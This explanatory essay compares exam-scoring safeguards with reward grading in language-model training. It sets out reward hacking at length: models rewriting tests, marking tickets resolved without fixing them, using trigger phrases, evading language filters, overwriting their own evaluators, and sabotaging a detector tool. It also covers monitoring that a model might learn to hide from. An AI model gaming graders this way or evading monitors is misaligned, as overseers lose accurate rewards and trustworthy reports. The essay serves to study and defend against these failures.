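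In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the final scores. Averaging several judges did no better than using the best one. Their improved version gives more weight to confident judges and leaves out any rollout on which the judges strongly disagree. It beat each individual judge on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored by rubric, and on the hardest part of GPQA. The GPQA result is more persuasive because those questions have fixed answers, so a model can't score well by pleasing a judge.

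*Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model for 50 steps on about 322 prompts, with an average of about seven expert-checked criteria each, and the judging cost only about $12. The model improved most on the criteria for style, phrasing and format, but still failed some of those for content and facts. A developer who saw only the average reward would have missed this difference.

### The steps that AI developers leave out

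Published work on rubrics includes most of the ETS steps somewhere, but seldom together.

| Step in essay scoring | Counterpart for a training task | An example, and how it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Write the task and rubric together | Experts write the prompt and criteria and review each other's work | Sharma and colleagues, at about 28 hours per question |
| Try the rubric on real responses and revise it | Score some rollouts and rewrite the criteria that cause trouble | Han and Kim, but without experts' scores to guide the changes |
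| Choose sample responses | Attach passing, borderline and failing rollouts to each criterion | Huynh and colleagues, with three essays and mixed results |
| Make scorers pass a qualifying test | Compare candidate judges with trusted scores | *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the trusted scores are a panel's majority vote |
| Plant responses with agreed scores | Rescore a fixed set of rollouts during training | Nagl proposes calibration against independent human grades, but for exams |
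| Score a share twice | Use several judges | Liu and colleagues |
| Resolve large disagreements | Send the rollout to a person | Liu and colleagues drop the rollout instead |

Dropping rollouts that judges disagree on is sensible in training, since a model can learn from the others, whereas an examinee needs a score. However, this may discard the unusual but correct answers that ETS trains its scorers to recognise. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic legal grader on defensible alternative solutions.

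Money doesn't explain why double scoring is rare. Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 verdicts, roughly a fifth of a cent each. At that price, five judges could apply 20 criteria to all 64 rollouts of a task for about $12, compared with $480 for the rollouts themselves by the longer estimate. Long answers would cost more to judge than Han and Kim's short texts.

The experts' time is the main expense. If two experts each spend five minutes scoring a paragraph, 50 paragraphs take them about eight hours, or about $800 at $100 an hour. That is too much for one task but reasonable for a rubric template that supports 200 tasks. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), a group at ETS, have proposed best practices for collecting evidence that scores from generative AI are valid, so a developer doesn't have to invent the procedure.

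The planted responses need the most adaptation. An exam board plants them because its scorers get tired or gradually change their standards. A judging model doesn't get tired, and a developer can keep using the same version of it, but the responses change during training. The judge's qualifying test, which used the model's early paragraphs, may not have included anything like those the model writes 1,000 steps later, and rescoring the old set wouldn't show how well the judge scores the new ones. The experts would therefore need to score a fresh sample of rollouts from time to time, perhaps 20 at each saved checkpoint, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

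## What changes when the test-taker is trained on the question?

A student who finds the answer by counting repeated terms in the options scores without showing the skill being tested, and so does a model that rewrites the tests its code should pass. The student's trick is an example of testwiseness, and the model's is an example of its counterpart, reward hacking. The student rarely finds out whether the trick worked, but training makes the model more likely to use it again.

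### How exams handle questions that people have seen

Removing cues makes guessing harder, but some examinees already know the questions. Adaptive exams are especially vulnerable because they reuse questions from a pool. Liu, Han and Li describe the usual precautions in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2019). One common method lets the computer choose only questions that fewer than 20% of examinees have seen, and one large programme changed its pool every ten days.

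Limiting how often a question is used is a rough safeguard. *Defining Item Compromise* (Zara, 2006) points out that hundreds of thousands of people can see a question without its leaking, while showing it to a single dishonest candidate can be enough. Zara therefore calls a question compromised only if it has become easier, or its statistics have otherwise changed, and there is good reason to blame leaks or overuse. For example, a question about HIV written in 1983 would be easier now even if it had never leaked, because the public knows more about the disease. Exam boards can also restrict retakes and withhold every question that a returning candidate has already seen. Zara mentions a national programme that was gathering evidence that some candidates used their first attempt to study the questions.

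Adaptive exams make leaks easier to spot. The computer picks questions that match each examinee's ability, so the share of correct answers to a given question should stay near 50%, or about 65% if a weak examinee has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly. Liu, Han and Li fit a curve to the daily results and flag a question when its share of correct answers rises, whether quickly or slowly. The curve also estimates when the leak began, so staff know which scores to recheck.

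In January 2024 the American medical licensing programme, USMLE, announced that it had invalidated a group of scores linked to Nepal and would require new exams (USMLE, 2024). The Hospitalist (2024) reported the details from court papers. Examinees at the Nepal test centre averaged 240 on one exam in 2022, while no other centre in the world averaged above 227. They also answered unusually fast, and more of them booked in the months before new questions entered the pool. Some online posts advised candidates to use all their time to avoid suspicion. The programme questioned the scores of 832 people.

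Researchers disagree about how much seeing a question in advance helps test-takers. *Three controversies over item disclosure in medical licensure examinations* cites a study of an English test that found a considerable effect, and studies of the SAT and a Canadian medical exam that found little. Exam boards retire leaked questions anyway, because they would rather replace a question than report scores people don't trust.

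### Why a loophole does more damage in training

These precautions don't transfer directly. Under Erdil and colleagues' assumptions, a model attempts each task 64 times in each of five training runs, or 320 times in all. Limiting those attempts would defeat the purpose of training, and the developer hopes the pass rate will rise. Zara's distinction is still useful, though, because repeated attempts are harmless until the model earns the reward on one of them without doing the work.

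The exploit may then become a habit that works on other tasks. Auriel W describes a customer support agent whose reward depends on a ticket changing from "open" to "resolved". The agent learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. Because the click works on every ticket, while each honest solution depends on the particular customer, the updates from all the tasks reinforce the click.

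Such habits may spread beyond the original tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on an Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When asked to build a tool for detecting misaligned models, it produced a weaker one. Further training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when programming. The researchers had prepared the model with artificial documents, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without that preparation.

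### What share of the rewards are exploits?

Suppose the grader accepts every honest solution and every exploit. The share of rewarded rollouts that are exploits is:

share = exploit rate ÷ (honest rate + exploit rate)

With an exploit rate of 1%, the honest success rate makes an enormous difference:

| Rollouts that solve the task honestly | Rollouts that exploit the grader | Exploits among rewarded rollouts |
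|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 33% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% |
| 30% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 70% | 1% | 1% |

The same grader fault accounts for a third of the rewards on the hardest task and a fiftieth on the task that the model solves half the time. Buyers want tasks with pass rates as low as 2% or 3%, which are the most sensitive to grader faults.

On the 2% task, about 13% of groups of 64 rollouts will contain at least one exploit and no honest solution, so the update from such a group reinforces only cheating. On the 50% task, such groups almost never occur.

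The calculation needs a qualification, because a wrong reward isn't always an exploit. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed graders that make random mistakes. In their model, the direction of learning depends on a single number:

J = share of correct work accepted − share of wrong work accepted

The model improves if J is above zero, though more slowly as J shrinks, and gets worse if J is below zero. On the 2% task, the grader accepts all the correct work and about 1% of the incorrect work, so J is 0.99. If that 1% were random, training would hardly suffer, even though a third of the rewards would still be wrong. Random mistakes reward a different wrong answer each time, so the model doesn't form a habit from them, as it can when a loophole rewards the same behaviour every time.

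An exploit doesn't always take over, either. Rad and colleagues' model also implies that when several behaviours all earn the reward, the one most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. If all the honest solutions used one method, that method would start at 2% and beat the exploit, which starts at 1%. But if they were split evenly among three methods, each would start below 1% and the exploit would win. Real training is more complicated, but the starting rates matter.

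### Rejecting correct work and accepting wrong work

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested consistent grader faults under controlled conditions. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each model began with about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an accurate grader. The researchers then built one fault at a time into the grader:

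| Fault in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower progress at first, then recovery |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

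The models got around graders that rejected correct work. When the graders rejected answers in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repeated words that got past the software that detected English. Both could earn rewards for correct sums again. But if a grader rejected every answer in some subject, the model could not get around it and would learn nothing in that subject.

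Graders that accepted wrong work removed the model's incentive to improve. With the "close enough" grader, nearly every rollout was passing by about step 50, so scores barely differed between rollouts. The two trigger words, "Certainly" and "python", had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. Answers that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly. Answers with "python" contained code that the model couldn't run, followed by an invented result, and training made such answers more common.

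The number of wrong answers a grader accepted at the start was a poor predictor of how much harm it would do. Egashira and colleagues halved the "close enough" range so that the grader accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more harm, probably because it pushed the models' estimates in one direction.

Some faults did fade. When a trigger phrase was rare at the start and usually appeared in wrong answers, the models used it less as training went on, and it had little effect. This is good news for a developer whose model can already do much of the work, but less reassuring on a task with a 2% honest pass rate, where the model earns few honest rewards to offset those from the exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that models able to tamper with their own graders do so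 most readily when honest rewards are scarce.

Real graders have caused similar collapses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judging model tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed on a maths benchmark, mostly into empty answers.

Egashira and colleagues also used an accurate grader for some of the training steps. One step in ten was enough to rescue most of the stalled runs, though the "python" run needed it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct work.

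### When training tolerates mistakes

Several experiments suggest that a grader doesn't need to be perfect. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 374 short programming problems. For some groups of rollouts, they reversed every test result, so good programs scored badly and bad ones scored well. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average final score stayed within one percentage point of the score with an accurate grader, although the uncertainty range included a loss of almost three points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

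Arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Reversing a whole group's results reverses its update, so if 20% of groups are reversed, they cancel the updates from another 20% and leave 60% of the learning signal. Reversing the results of individual rollouts did more damage. With 10% reversed, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 for individual rollouts and to 0.891 for whole groups.

Plesner and colleagues chose new errors each time they gave the model a problem, and they say that their experiments don't represent persistent blind spots in a grader, which include loopholes. When they replaced the tests with a judging model, which can have such blind spots, the best score was 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.704 with a smaller one. They ran the experiment only once with each judge. All three researchers work at Handshake AI, which sells training data, so the company has some interest in the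 answer.

Even consistent grading faults can be fairly harmless if the model can't learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests accepted some wrong programs. The training reward rose by 8.4 points more than it should have, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the number of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

Training with random rewards raised one maths model's benchmark score by 21 points, compared with 29 points for accurate rewards. Other families of models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them. A better score after training is therefore weak evidence that the grader was right.

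Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while training stalls or collapses when the model can learn to get wrong work accepted. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. They found no training experiments on longer tasks in which a model works with software, though the SWE-Gym experiment described earlier comes close. A developer who trains a model on spreadsheet tasks is assuming that the pattern carries over.

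### Rubric scores that rise while the answers get worse

A judging model can have many small loopholes at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of real quality, the judge's biases and random error. Training can raise the score by exploiting the biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers.

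*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured this with a weak and a strong training judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked whether the answers really met the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept. With the weak judge on medical questions, the three unanimously rejected 39% of the new passes early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

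In about a third of the wrong passes, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. This supports the advice to give each requirement its own criterion, but it leads to a different problem, which appeared even with the strong judge. When three leading models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much less concise and somewhat less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid.

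*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up scores on separate criteria. It trained a small model on medical rubrics and tested it on a medical benchmark. The model's score on detailed checklists like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that doctors had written, and that it hadn't trained on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

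The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming one more relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

Grouping the criteria, so that a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss without rewording them. A fuller version of the method, which also lists failures that cancel a group's points, raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Adding up points is therefore only part of the problem. The problem also did not appear in writing and dialogue, where judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained models.

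The spreadsheet rubric has the same weakness, because a table with wrong totals can still earn half the points. The author could make correct totals a condition for earning any other points, as essay scorers do with essential features.

### Trying to earn the reward without doing the task

Exam reviewers look for cues, but they don't normally ask someone who knows no medicine to pass a medical exam by any means available. Task authors need to do something very similar, by having an attacker, either a person or a model, try to get the grader's approval without doing the work. The author fixes the flaws the attacker finds, and the attacker tries again. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

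For the spreadsheet task, the attacker might submit an empty "Summary" sheet, or a neat table with made-up totals. For the paragraph, the attacker might write only that it meets every requirement. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that judges can give high scores to answers that merely claim to be correct. Telling the judge to quote the text that met each criterion lowered those scores.

Ordinary rollouts are a poor substitute for deliberately trying to exploit the grader. If a model exploits the grader on 1% of rollouts, a tryout of ten has only about a 10% chance of including an exploit, while the 320 rollouts in training have a 96% chance. An author who relies on a short tryout will therefore usually approve the task, and the model will usually exploit the grader during training.

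The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports that, on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker got a repair known to be wrong past the tests on 18% of tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. An automatic process then fixed nine of 11 vulnerable coding tasks for $3.60. In another study, stricter graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate of honest attempts.

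Repairing a test to close a loophole can make it reject correct answers. When language models wrote new tests to close loopholes, 62% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. After each repair, the author should check that the test still accepts the reference solution and at least one correct answer that looks different, such as a table with its rows in another order.

### Reading the rewarded rollouts during training

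The attacker won't find everything, so someone also has to watch the training run. The quickest method is to read only the rollouts that earned the reward. On the task with 2% honest solutions and 1% exploits, a group of 64 rollouts has about two passes, each with a one-in-three chance of being an exploit. At Auriel's pace of nine minutes each, reading them takes less than 20 minutes. Hard tasks are the most sensitive to grader faults, but they are also the quickest to check. On a task that the model passes half the time, reading every pass in one group would take about five hours, so the developer would have to sample.

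Exam monitoring suggests which rollouts to read first. A sudden jump in one task's pass rate, while similar tasks improve gradually, is like an exam question that abruptly becomes easier. Unusually short successful rollouts are like the fast answers in Nepal. Neither proves cheating. The model may have learned an efficient method, so somebody needs to check what it did.

When a model is trained on a rubric, the developer can compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) had a stronger judge from another model family rescore new answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge is always too generous, the gap between the scores stays constant. If its scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning what the training judge rewards. The stronger judge can share some of the same biases, so the absence of a gap is only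 modest reassurance.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitoring on a larger scale. The company paused its higher-risk training settings for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. It resumed most training but kept some settings paused until people could review them. It also designed the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If a monitor's output affects the reward, the model may learn to hide an exploit instead of stopping it, much as candidates learned from the online posts to answer more slowly.

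Once someone finds an exploit, the developer should stop using the task and repair its grader. USMLE could invalidate scores and order new exams, but a developer also has to deal with what the model has learned. The surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the exploit became common, which discards the training since then. Developers should also remove rollouts that contain exploits from any collection of successful rollouts used to train other models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which only 1.2% of such examples contained cheating, and two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

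### Why a clean tryout expires

A task can pass every check with today's model and still have a loophole that a better one will find, because using a loophole takes skill. Gupta and Joshi note that a model too weak to produce the exploit can't learn it. In one study, a Llama model resisted cheating that Qwen models of similar size learned. An author who tried the task only on the Llama model would have missed the loophole.

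A model's attempts to exploit a grader can also fail and stop, then resume and succeed later in the same training run. In one study where the model could overwrite its own evaluator, cheating disappeared for a while, then returned and eventually appeared in 99.9% of rollouts, so a check during the gap would have been misleading.

Judges may also become less reliable as the work they judge improves. In one study, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The stronger model's mistakes were evidently harder to spot, though the study didn't involve training.

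Exam questions have a milder version of this problem. A question that works for first-year students may be too easy for doctors, but the answer key is still right. In a training task, a grader that used to give correct scores can start giving wrong ones as the test-taker becomes more able. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance" and that it is fixing or removing settings that reward bad behaviour.

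Authors should therefore record which model attacked a task and when, just as exam boards date a question's statistics. They should repeat the attack whenever a clearly stronger model becomes available, and before anyone reuses an old task for a new model. The attacker should be at least as capable as the model in training. A developer training the strongest model in existence has no such attacker, except perhaps a later checkpoint of the same model, and so has to rely more on reading the rewarded rollouts.
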